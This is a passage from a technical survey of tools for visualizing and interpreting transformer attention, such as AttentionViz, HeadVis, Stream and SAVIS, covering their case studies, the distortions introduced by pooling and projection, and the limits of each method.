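After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match. The plots are therefore a good guide for BERT and a rougher one for GPT-2. These correlations seem to be for the full 64-dimensional vectors, and projecting those vectors to two or three dimensions with t-SNE, UMAP or PCA adds further distortion. Neighbouring points may also have no attention between them, because the plot mixes 200 sentences and a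 head can't attend from one sentence to another or, in GPT-2, from a token to a later one.

### Spirals in BERT and a gap in GPT-2

AttentionViz opens with a grid of all 144 heads, with one small scatter plot for each. Clicking on a plot enlarges it, and clicking on a point shows its sentence with lines between the words, as in BertViz. Users can colour the points by position in the sentence or by vector length, and search for a word in every head at once.

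Several heads in BERT's layer 3 produced spirals. When Yeh and colleagues coloured one by position, the tokens ran in order from the outside of the spiral to the inside, and the sentence view showed that each token attended to the next. Other heads produced many small clumps, which also reflected position, often more tightly. Where queries and keys overlapped heavily, tokens attended to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word. Searching for a word was a quick way to tell whether a head responded to meaning or position. The head tended to respond to meaning if all the word's occurrences gathered in one place, and to position if they were scattered.

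The shapes hardly changed between datasets, except on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. There, the points for some later BERT heads formed stacked bands. These heads attended mainly to the start, middle and end of the text, and Yeh and colleagues suggest that the heads locate the boundary between the two sentences.

The plots showed that queries and keys in GPT-2 often differ greatly in length. Queries were shorter than keys by 4.59 on average, whereas in BERT they were longer by 0.41. None of the experts Yeh and colleagues consulted could explain this. The gap can't affect the attention weights by itself, since the rescaling by $c$ removes it without changing any score. It may still matter during training, because a later paper on vision transformers identified uncontrolled growth in query and key lengths as a cause of instability.

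Many of GPT-2's later heads also sent most of their attention to the first token. Vig had reported this in 2019, yet it surprised all the experts. AttentionViz can hide the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. This reveals patterns otherwise obscured by the first token, but it also inflates the remaining weights. If the first token receives 0.96 and two others receive 0.03 and 0.01, hiding the first changes those to 0.75 and 0.25.

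The head that Yeh and colleagues checked most thoroughly came from a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. Each patch's query and key lay almost on top of each other, and a heatmap showed patches attending only to themselves. The head's query and key matrices had a correlation of 0.94, so it had learned nearly the same projection for queries and keys. They did not run a comparable test on the weights behind the spirals.

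The experts were seven researchers. Five described their needs before the design was finished, and two of those five later tried the tool, along with two newcomers. Several of them considered the grid of all heads the most valuable part, although one worried that it could be overwhelming. Another liked the spirals but knew that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Three wondered how much of the structure came from position alone, which led to a proposal to remove the model's position information and redraw the plots. The four were interviewed just after watching a demonstration, so they could say what they found useful, but their interviews don't establish whether users of the tool reach correct conclusions. Yeh and colleagues describe AttentionViz as exploratory. They left out the value vectors because they saw no clear way to place them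 among the queries and keys.

Two of the AttentionViz researchers later worked on a method that starts from a hypothesis instead of a shape. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a property, such as the category a word belongs to. For each query, they collect one key that matches it in that property and one that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. They then average the table of products $qk^{\top}$ over each group and subtract:

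$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

The remainder is the part of the query-key interaction due to that property, and a standard matrix factorization turns it into a few directions among the queries and a few among the keys. In a synthetic task with two hidden properties, Lee and colleagues swapped two tokens' key coordinates along the directions they had found for both properties. All the attention moved from the original token to the new one, while the same swap along random directions moved much less. The evidence for the spirals includes no intervention of this kind. The method can find only the properties that someone thought to test, and these may not be the units in which the model works. It also fails to separate properties cleanly when a head's vectors have too few dimensions for all the properties they encode.

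### From a map of heads to a single attention weight

HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for finding out what an attention head does across a large collection of ordinary text. A user can move from all the heads in a model to one head, then to one text, and finally to a single pair of tokens. Luger, Kamath and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, in *HeadVis* (2026).

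The first display is a scatter plot in which each point is a head. The user chooses what sets the points' position and colour, such as the layer or a measure of how the head attends. Heads with extreme values are often easy to interpret. The induction score, for example, is the average attention that a head gives from a repeated token in ordinary text to the token after the earlier occurrence. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, ranked the 192 heads of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by this score. In a text that repeats the name of a beetle species, one of the top heads attended each time to the continuation of the earlier mention.

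The second display shows texts on which the head is active. HeadVis prints each text normally and colours each token by the largest attention weight it gives to any token. Hovering over a token shows where its attention goes. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs only 1,000 coloured tokens instead of a heatmap with a million cells, but the reader sees only one row of the attention matrix at a time. The texts are grouped into ten bands, from those on which the head is most active to those on which it is least active, so users can also look at texts between the extremes. According to the documentation of Anthropic's *headvis*, the public version of the tool, the largest weights are calculated without the first token. Otherwise, the attention sink would dominate the colours in many heads. As a result, a head can look active on a text even when it gives nearly all its attention to the sink.

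A third display uses PCA to check whether a head treats different kinds of token pair differently. HeadVis selects the pairs for which the head writes the largest vectors to the residual stream, and plots their queries, keys and outputs separately. The output is the vector that the head copies from the attended token, multiplied by the attention weight. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat this as a source of hypotheses, because two behaviours may differ in a direction that has no effect on attention, or may separate only in dimensions that the plot leaves out. Behaviours in which the head writes only small vectors won't appear in the plots, because HeadVis doesn't select those pairs.

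### Splitting one attention score into features

The displays described so far don't show why a particular query matches a particular key. HeadVis addresses this with QK attribution, a method developed by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). The method relies on features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent recognisable properties of the text, such as "the current token is a first name". Researchers find features by training a separate network to rebuild the residual stream from a small number of active features. The network used for HeadVis has 10 million features in total.

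Suppose the residual stream at the query position is a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the one at the key position is a sum of features $f_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Apart from the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the attention score is then

$$x_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, f_j\right) + \text{remainder}$$

Each term of the sum corresponds to one pair of features, and the bracket measures how strongly the head's QK circuit connects them. The remainder contains constant terms and whatever the features don't capture. HeadVis lists the pairs by the size of their terms.

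One prompt that Kamath and colleagues studied mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later ends with "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers to illustrate why the head attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Feature strengths are in brackets.

| | Key feature: token after "Mary" (3) | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Query feature: "Mary" (2)** | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 |
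| **Query feature: name of an aunt or uncle (1)** | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 |

The score of 4.8 comes almost entirely from two pairs, with little from the mixed pairs. Kamath and colleagues found the same arrangement in the real model, so the head attends to "Sue" for two independent reasons, which a heatmap would show as a single dark cell.

OV attribution does the same for what the head copies. Each term links a feature at the attended token to a feature that the head writes at the attending token. The term's size depends on the attention weight, the strength of the feature at the attended token, and how strongly the OV circuit maps that feature to the one the head writes.

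QK attribution explains an attention score but not the resulting weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other keys. A term that is the same for every key has no effect on attention, which is also why AttentionViz can shift all the keys together. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to inspect the competing positions by hand. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the score also depends partly on information that isn't in the residual stream.

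A list of large terms also doesn't show that the model's answer depends on them. To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed features only where certain heads read them. In a shorter version of the prompt, about an Aunt Sally, they weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" in the important heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They think so many heads were necessary because later heads start attending when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

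### A head that matches rhymes

Luger and colleagues began by investigating induction, because they knew what to expect. They located induction heads by their score on the scatter plot and found them throughout the model. In early layers, these heads mostly respond to literal repetition. In middle layers, many respond to looser matches, which the induction score partly misses because it compares only tokens.

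In a poem, one such head's highest attention weight was from the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction couldn't explain this, because "gleam" hadn't occurred before. QK attribution paired a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit linked a feature for a line break to one that makes the model produce a line break. The head therefore copies in the same way as any induction head, but matches by sound instead of spelling. Other heads matched opposites, words across languages, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists.

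In this case, Luger and colleagues found the puzzle in the coloured text and used the attributions to solve it. If the explanation is right, replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme should reduce attention to that line break, but they do not report that experiment.

### One head with three behaviours

For the second case, they returned to a head from earlier work. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, even though its input is tokens with no visual layout. The head, which is in an early layer, contributes by attending from one line break to the previous one, which helps compute the line width.

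On ordinary text, this head also did two other things. The model cuts the years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It does the same within long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at, and they formed distinct clusters in the PCA plots of the queries, the keys and the outputs. The colours in those plots came from simple rules about the tokens, not from the PCA, so the clusters did not have to match them. The match made Luger and colleagues "fairly confident" that the head has several unrelated behaviours.

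They then tried one fixed prompt with many different years. The head attended strongly within the years 1000 to 1986 and only weakly from 1987 on. They had seen no sign of this limit in the attention patterns or in the attributions, which paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow. Luger and colleagues do not explain the limit. They could discover from the displays that the head responds to years, but they needed a systematic sweep to find out which ones.

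They also describe a stronger test of the claim that the head combines three behaviours. The test is to construct three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check that their combined output matches the original head's. Nobody had done this at the time of publication.

### An "answer selection" head that does more

The third head already had a name. Kamath and colleagues had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, certain heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature. When they weakened that feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's choice changed accordingly. They cautioned that such a label describes what a head does on the prompt studied, and that the head may play a different role elsewhere.

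Results from HeadVis supported this. None of the texts on which the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. The attention patterns on those texts only vaguely suggested the head's role, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers. PCA didn't help either, because the points formed one continuous cloud.

The attributions were more informative, showing that the head's OV circuit always copied something from the attended token. Its QK circuit matched features marking content as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. This held for a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, although each involved different features. "Answer selection" was therefore one instance of the head's broader role of helping the model repeat earlier content by working out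 what the model is about to mention.

The head might still have many separate behaviours that merely follow the same template. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that then pointed in a similar direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream, but the head brings them close together. When they repeated the analysis with a feature for years in the line-width head, the related features all concerned years. This suggests that the answer-selection head treats different kinds of relevant content as one thing.

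Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They had examined only a handful of examples, and their description is too loose to make clear what would count against it. With a precise description, they could search every text in the collection for exceptions.

### The city that doesn't belong

The last head was the hardest to interpret. The tokens most involved in its attention were mainly names of places, with some people and sports teams. But in one text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" in a remark about having a real laugh. In another, it attended from "Knicks" but not from "Nets" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, who is better known for playing for the Nets.

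Luger and colleagues typed in sentences to test whether the head attends to things that don't belong together. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries. The researchers then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one of them is elsewhere. In 98% of these sentences, from the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

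Luger and colleagues found a reason for this in the head's vectors. They computed the query for each country and subtracted the average over all countries, then did the same with the keys of cities. The average cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses the relationship. These numbers also suggest that the head gives low scores to a country's own cities, which shifts attention to the remaining tokens, and that it doesn't select foreign cities as such. They call this same-set suppression.

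The puzzling link from "Ivory" to "a" had a similar explanation. QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature at the query with a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to rank the model's heads by how much they attend from "a" to "chikumbuso", and found an earlier head that writes these Zambia features at "a". The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so a reader could not have found this explanation from the words alone.

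They tested the explanation by replacing "Ivory Coast" in the text:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| Median of 51 other African countries | 0.27 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates the effect of matching countries. At least half of the 51 other replacements, none of which is Zambia, also cut the attention by more than two thirds, so something about "Ivory Coast" itself must have made the original weight unusually high. Comparing 0.08 with 0.27 is fairer and still supports suppression, but less strongly.

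Luger and colleagues couldn't explain why the head is active on some of the texts, even with the pattern in mind. Some of the texts have nothing to do with places, and in others the head connects places in the same region with no odd one out. They believe they have isolated one part of what the head does with places. The controlled sentences establish that this part exists, but they were written to bring it out, so they can't show how much of the head's behaviour it explains.

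### When a head is the wrong unit

If one head can have three unrelated behaviours, a picture of that head mixes them together and makes each harder to see. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can have unrelated behaviours more easily than a single neuron in a feed-forward block can. A neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart, whereas a head can write in a different direction for each behaviour.

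Conversely, a single behaviour might be spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues suspected that this happens but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. To meet their strict requirement, a behaviour had to be hard to recognise in any one head and become clear only when several were viewed together. An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), trained a replacement for attention layers that was made of smaller units, and found one unit that performs induction only for the word "you". Two ordinary heads shared this behaviour almost equally, but both were recognisable as induction heads individually, so the example does not meet the requirement.

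Five months after HeadVis, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reported stronger evidence. It divided a model's weights into components without regard to head boundaries, and found that the components in attention layers usually span several heads. Its examples include attention to the previous token and attention to the previous syntactic boundary. If that is typical, a display of one head at a time will often show only part of a behaviour, however many texts it covers.

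Finer units may not be simple either. Several methods break an attention layer into units that each write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues object that this scatters some behaviours over many units, such as copying in induction heads, which has to work for thousands of different tokens. They also don't know how often heads rely on competition between keys, for instance by attending to one kind of token if it is present and to another otherwise. HeadVis examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it wouldn't show such a rule.

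### What the public version leaves out

The open-source release contains a working interface but only outlines of the programs that supply its data. Users have to write the code that runs their model over a collection of text and computes the measures for each head, and Anthropic suggests having Claude write it. QK and OV attributions also require a set of features for the model, which users must find or train themselves. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions to it.

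Luger and colleagues used two functions internally that they did not release. One shows the head's attention on any text the user types in, and the other ranks all the heads in a model by their attention between two chosen tokens. The documentation specifies how a user's own server could provide the first. Both were essential to the case of the foreign cities, where the researchers found the pattern by typing in sentences and used the ranking to find the earlier head that had written the Zambia features. Someone with only the ready-made displays can repeat the first steps of that investigation but not the ones that settled it.

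Anthropic publicly hosts these displays for a selection of heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku and all the heads of Google's Gemma 3 1B. Lin and Chanin have added more than 36,000 heads from 37 models to Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. To limit file size, the HeadVis format stores only the largest attention weights in each row, or those above a threshold.

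## Sparse Tracing: attention in texts too long for a heatmap

HeadVis shows one row of an attention matrix at a time, which avoids the problem of the matrix's size. In a long text, a head's full attention matrix is too large to hold in memory or display on a screen. Leading models now accept a million tokens, but many interpretability studies leave texts of more than 100 tokens to future work. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) propose drawing only the small part of each attention map that the model needs to produce its next words. They call this approach Sparse Tracing, and Stream is their algorithm for it.

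### Twenty gigabytes for one head

In a text of 100,000 tokens, one head's attention matrix has 10 billion cells, which take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of 8 heads, or 272 heads, so its matrices would take up 5.44 TB. Rosser and colleagues give 3.84 TB, which would be correct for 192 heads.

Many of those cells have to be zero. The causal mask empties almost half of them, which reduces the total to 2.72 TB. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) also points out that five out of six layers in Gemma 3 restrict each token to the latest 1,024 tokens. A head in such a layer has about 100 million usable cells instead of 5 billion, and storing only the usable cells of every head would take roughly half a terabyte. Models without such windows don't allow this saving. At a million tokens, the full matrix of a single head takes 2 TB.

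Models can process long texts because fast attention code never stores the full attention matrix. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a method that computes exact attention in tiles, without writing the whole matrix to the GPU's main memory, so there is no matrix to draw afterwards. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for a library that many researchers use to run open models, lists several such fast versions. The basic version, "eager", does build the full matrix, and some users who requested attention weights got empty results until they switched to it.

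A visualization tool can store the queries and keys instead of the attention map and recompute attention when someone wants to see it. If each vector has 64 numbers, one head's queries and keys take about 26 MB for 100,000 tokens. Recomputing a row requires at most 100,000 query-key products, which is quick. The complete map requires 5 billion, and no screen could show the result.

### A hundred cells in one pixel

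If an attention head's map for 10,000 tokens is drawn as an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a 10-by-10 block of cells but can have only one colour. The software can pick one of the 100 cells, average them or take the largest value.

| In the full map | Pick every tenth row and column | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated weight of 0.9 | 0.9 one time in 100, otherwise lost | 0.009 | 0.9 |
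| A vertical stripe of 0.9, one token wide | 0.9 one time in ten, otherwise lost | 0.09 | 0.9, but ten tokens wide |
| Even attention of 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Sampling is especially unreliable for diagonals. If it keeps rows and columns 10, 20, 30 and so on, an induction line 50 places back appears in full, but one 49 places back disappears. Averaging preserves the total amount of attention in each area but makes an isolated strong weight look like background. Taking the maximum keeps that weight but makes such weights look more common than they are. If every token gives 0.9 of its attention to one earlier token chosen at random, the strong weights fill about 0.02% of the lower triangle. After maximum pooling, they fill about 2% of its pixels. A single row of pixels can show ten weights of 0.9, although no token can have more than one.

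Plotting software often makes this choice automatically. Matplotlib, a widely used Python library, takes a weighted average of oversized data by default, according to its documentation page *Image resampling*. It colours the cells before blending them, so neighbouring red and blue stripes can turn purple, a colour that isn't on the scale. This matters most for maps with both positive and negative values, such as maps of a model's weights, which also have too many cells for a screen.

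Sampling can also create moiré patterns, in which fine, regular detail shows up as a coarser pattern that isn't in the data. If a map has a vertical line every 11 tokens and the software keeps every tenth column, the image shows a line only every 110 tokens. Attention maps are vulnerable to this because long texts can produce peaks at regular intervals, as *VSPrefill* reports. Enlarging a map slightly can also add false lines. When Matplotlib stretches 450 cells over 530 pixels without smoothing, it draws some rows and columns twice, and a reader could mistake the resulting grid for stripes of attention.

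Other tools let the user choose how to combine the values in each pixel. hvPlot's *Resampling Options* includes the mean, minimum, maximum and count. Datashader's *Plotting Pitfalls* lists undersampling and oversaturation among the problems that are minor in small datasets but very serious in large ones. For attention, it helps to draw the average and the maximum side by side. A pixel that is dark in the maximum but pale in the average contains a few strong weights, which the reader can zoom in on.

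An image of Llama-2-7B that circulated online was made with maximum pooling to fit the whole model into a width of 1,000 pixels. The attention matrices of all 32 layers are on the left, and the residual stream and feed-forward activations are on the right. The residual stream has 4,096 values per token and each feed-forward block computes 11,008, so every pixel on the right represents several values. If the values were random and centred on zero, the largest of 11 would average about 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Unless the pooling used absolute values, such an image makes activations look more positive than they are, and it makes wide layers look brighter than narrow ones. The image's maker thought it was pretty but probably not especially useful for interpretability.

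### Sentences in place of pixels

Sentences are easier for a reader to interpret than pixels, which divide a text at arbitrary points. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAVIS, a tool that shows one dot for each pair of sentences. A Wikipedia article with 2,233 tokens and 50 sentences has about 5 million token pairs but only 2,500 sentence pairs. Hovering over a dot displays the two sentences, and the user can then open the token-level attention between them in BertViz.

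SAVIS takes the maximum attention weight over the layers, over all pairs of tokens in the two sentences, and over the heads. Seo and colleagues chose the maximum over the average to preserve strong signals from individual heads. But the model they used, Gemma 7B, has 28 layers of 16 heads, so two sentences of 45 tokens each produce about 900,000 attention weights, and the dot shows only the largest. One previous-token head anywhere in the model is enough to link every sentence strongly to the one before it. In one of their examples, a rating has the maximum score of 1.0 with the sentence of reasoning just before it, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning influenced the rating. That may be true, but two unrelated neighbouring sentences could get the same score.

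They tested SAVIS with 20 participants, who spent 60 minutes on each of two collections: 100 public comments on a US environmental law and 230 Amazon reviews. A language model had rated each text on four aspects of the writer's relationship with the organization, such as trust and satisfaction. The participants looked for errors and revised the prompt to correct them. Before any revision, the ratings were 77.5% accurate for the comments and 82.5% for the reviews. Each cell below gives the result for the comments, then for the reviews.

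| Tool | Errors found | Minutes per error | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 / 1.8 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 83.1 / 83.1 |
| BertViz | 5.3 / 6.1 | 11.5 / 11.6 | 86.3 / 83.7 |
| Dodrio, another attention viewer | 6.9 / 7.4 | 8.8 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 84.5 |
| SAVIS | 7.2 / 7.8 | 7.9 / 7.4 | 88.5 / 85.0 |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 / 9.0 | 8.3 / 7.5 | 91.8 / 87.7 |

The combination did best, which suggests that people benefit from an overview that leads to the details. With 20 participants, the differences between SAVIS and Dodrio are too small to rank them. The comparison also doesn't establish that the attention scores themselves helped. SAVIS also makes people read a model's reasoning one sentence at a time, and they might have found as many errors with a scrambled map. Adding a group that received such a map would show whether the scores helped.

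Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also reduce attention to pairs of sentences, but they average the token weights and keep the heads separate. They studied the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, looking for "thought anchors", sentences with an outsized influence on the rest. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained from Alibaba's Qwen wrote the 20 solutions they used, which covered ten difficult maths problems. The average solution had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so averaging over sentence pairs reduced its map from nearly 18 million cells to about 21,000.

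For each head, Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread this attention widely, but some, which they call receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences. They identify receiver heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. It is 3 for a bell curve, but 98 if one sentence out of 100 receives all the attention. When they split the problems into two halves, the heads' kurtosis values in the two halves correlated at 0.67, so the role is fairly consistent across problems.

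Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations. To test whether those sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue the text 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. They excluded continuations that began by restating the sentence, then compared what the model wrote next. Sentences with a larger effect on later sentences tended to receive more attention from receiver heads, but the correlation was only 0.22. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis tended to attend to the same sentences, with an agreement of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Some of this agreement may come from sentence position, which Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge as a confounder.

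They therefore also blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. In one problem, the model had to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. Its solution first proposed 20, then calculated 19, pointed out the conflict and explained that leading zeros don't count. The map of blocking effects linked the sentence proposing to recheck the first answer with the one stating the conflict and the one explaining it. This map looks like an attention heatmap, but each cell shows the effect of an intervention. Models are never trained with attention blocked this way, however, so some of the changes may be a reaction to the blocking itself. Across the 20 solutions, the blocking effects correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart.

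### How Stream decides what to keep

Averaging sentences still requires computing every attention weight. Stream tries to find the important parts without doing so. It adapts Hierarchically Pruned (HiP) Attention, one of many methods that speed up models by computing only some of the attention. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Cut the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens, which is about the length of a sentence.
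2. Take one block of queries, divide the text into $k$ equal stretches, and cut each stretch in half.
3. Score each half by its first permitted block of keys. The score is the largest query-key product between any token in the query block and any token in that key block.
4. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores and discard the others. Cut the survivors in half and score them again, until each is a single block.

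The result is a mask that keeps $k$ key blocks for every query block. A text of 1,024 tokens has 32 blocks. With $k = 4$, the search for the last query block starts with four stretches of 8 blocks and narrows the candidates from 32 blocks to 16, then 8, then 4. For 32,768 tokens and the same $k$, the search computes eight scores in each of eight rounds, for a total of 64 instead of 1,024. Time grows in proportion to $T \log T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, and memory in proportion to $T$.

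Scoring a whole stretch by one of its blocks is a form of sampling, so it can miss important keys. Suppose the important key is in block 7 of the first stretch. Stream scores blocks 5 to 8 by block 5 alone, and if block 5 scores poorly, it discards block 7 without computing its score. The shortcut works best when strong attention comes in runs of neighbouring blocks, and less well for thin diagonals and isolated weights. *HISA* (2026) plotted DeepSeek-V3.2's attention on a long coding example and found that high weights tended to form runs, often matching a block of code or a formula.

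Stream at least avoids a distortion that affects faster methods, which average the queries and keys in each block before comparing them. Most current models encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key, and *Prism* (2026) shows that averaging cancels the fast rotations. If a pair turns by an angle $\theta$ from one token to the next and its content stays the same, the average over $B$ tokens keeps this fraction of its length:

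$$\lambda = \left|\frac{\sin(B\theta/2)}{B\sin(\theta/2)}\right|$$

When averaged over a block of 128 tokens, a pair that turns by 1 radian per token keeps about 1.5% of its length, while one that turns by 0.001 radians keeps more than 99.9%. The averages therefore keep broad information about meaning but lose most of the information about exact position, which previous-token heads and other narrow diagonals depend on.

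To choose $k$, Rosser and colleagues run the model with the masks in place and check whether it still produces the same next two tokens as it does without them. A binary search finds the smallest $k$ that passes. If 16 passes, for example, the search tries 8, and if 8 fails, it tries 12. They leave the first three layers unpruned because attention is more spread out there, and pruning it does more damage.

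### What is left of the maps

In the first case study, Rosser and colleagues applied Stream to reasoning texts of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. They could remove 97–99% of the links between tokens without changing the next two tokens. At 10,000 tokens, 1% of the lower triangle is still 500,000 cells, but these form only about 490 blocks on a 313-by-313 grid, which fits on a screen.

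The masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full maps. A full map of 10,000 tokens takes 200 MB, so a mask 60,000 times smaller takes about 3 KB. The mask is this small because it lists only which blocks Stream kept, not the weights inside them. A dark block is one that Stream kept, but a reader can't tell whether it contains one strong weight or a thousand moderate ones. Rosser and colleagues also draw a version of the mask weighted by score.

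The blocks that attracted the most attention from later text remained visible after pruning. Those at the beginning and end of the text stood out most. Rosser and colleagues attribute the first peak to attention sinks and the last to the strong diagonal near the end, so these peaks reveal little about reasoning. In longer texts, attention also peaked at planning, doubt and self-checking, which agrees with the findings of Bogdan and colleagues. In shorter texts, calculation dominated instead, although Bogdan and colleagues had found that it receives little attention from receiver heads.

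The receiver heads, those with the highest kurtosis, differed between text lengths and became harder to identify as the text grew. Rosser and colleagues selected them using block averages of the full attention, so this step still required computing every cell. Someone studying 100,000 tokens would need a less computationally intensive way to choose heads, and couldn't safely reuse the ones found in a shorter text.

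The second case study used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to retrieve a fact (the needle) planted in a long, irrelevant text. Here Rosser and colleagues chose the smallest $k$ that let Gemma 3 1B produce two consecutive tokens of the needle. They could discard 90–96% of the links in texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and the links to the needle were clearly visible in the pruned map.

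For a text of 1,000 tokens, they also compared a mask too sparse for the model to find the needle ($k = 3$) with one that was dense enough ($k = 6$). They drew the links found only in the second mask as paths through the layers. The needle's information seemed to reach the output by two routes, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks. Some of these additional links must matter, since retrieval succeeded only with the second mask, and removing them one route at a time would show which.

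Pruning also affected retrieval. Models usually retrieve needles best from the beginning or end of a text and worst from the middle. With heavier pruning, Gemma instead missed needles near the end, and retrieval failed in texts of more than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed $k$. With blocks of 32 tokens, the last query block chooses from 32 key blocks in a text of 1,000 tokens but from 313 in a text of 10,000, so the same $k$ removes a much larger share. They suggest letting $k$ vary. It is unclear how much pruning triggers the failures, because they describe higher values of their sparsity setting as more pruning, but their formula keeps more blocks at higher values.

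### Whether two tokens are enough

The maps are only as trustworthy as the test that determines how much to remove. Rosser and colleagues argue that two matching tokens are a reliable sign, because once $k$ was large enough to produce them, the model typically reproduced its entire output. They chose this test because they had no principled way to decide how much extra prediction error was too much.

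The test is much stronger for the needle than for the reasoning texts. A model can't guess two tokens of a random needle without finding it. In a reasoning text, the last few words may already determine the next two tokens, as when they complete a phrase or an equation, and a mask that removes every distant link would then pass. The test can also miss large changes in the model's confidence, because the right token may still be the most likely one after its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.40. Comparing the full probability distributions over a few hundred tokens would be a stricter test, and trying random masks with the same number of blocks would show how easy it is to pass.

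The outcome probably also depends on the task. Nawrot and colleagues tested six other pruning methods on nine tasks, using Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. When a question concerned a single document among distractors, removing 95% of the links did little harm. When the models had to find several facts, performance fell substantially at 80–90%. On tasks with widely scattered information, or where the model had to use most of the text, some methods lowered performance at only 50–67%. Stream removed 90–96% of the links in a test of finding one needle, which is one of the easier tasks, so that result may not carry over to a text whose parts the model has to combine.

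The effect of removing links also depends on text length. Removing 95% of them lowered performance by about 33% at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000, averaged over the tasks and methods. Removing a high percentage of links is therefore less impressive for a long text than for a short one, and doesn't mean that a head has become more selective.

Passing the test shows that the remaining links are sufficient for two tokens, but not that the model normally relies on them, since a different set might do equally well. Removing only those links would test whether the model needs them. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for Stream. Stream also ignores the feed-forward layers and the residual stream. It selects blocks by their query-key products, so an attention sink can take one of the $k$ places in almost every row even if its values contribute little.

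The pruned map may not resemble the head's actual attention. *RRAttention* (2026), which introduces another method for speeding up models, checks this by showing the blocks its method selects next to the most important blocks in the full attention, for texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. This check takes a lot of compute, but a few texts are enough to show which shapes a method tends to lose.

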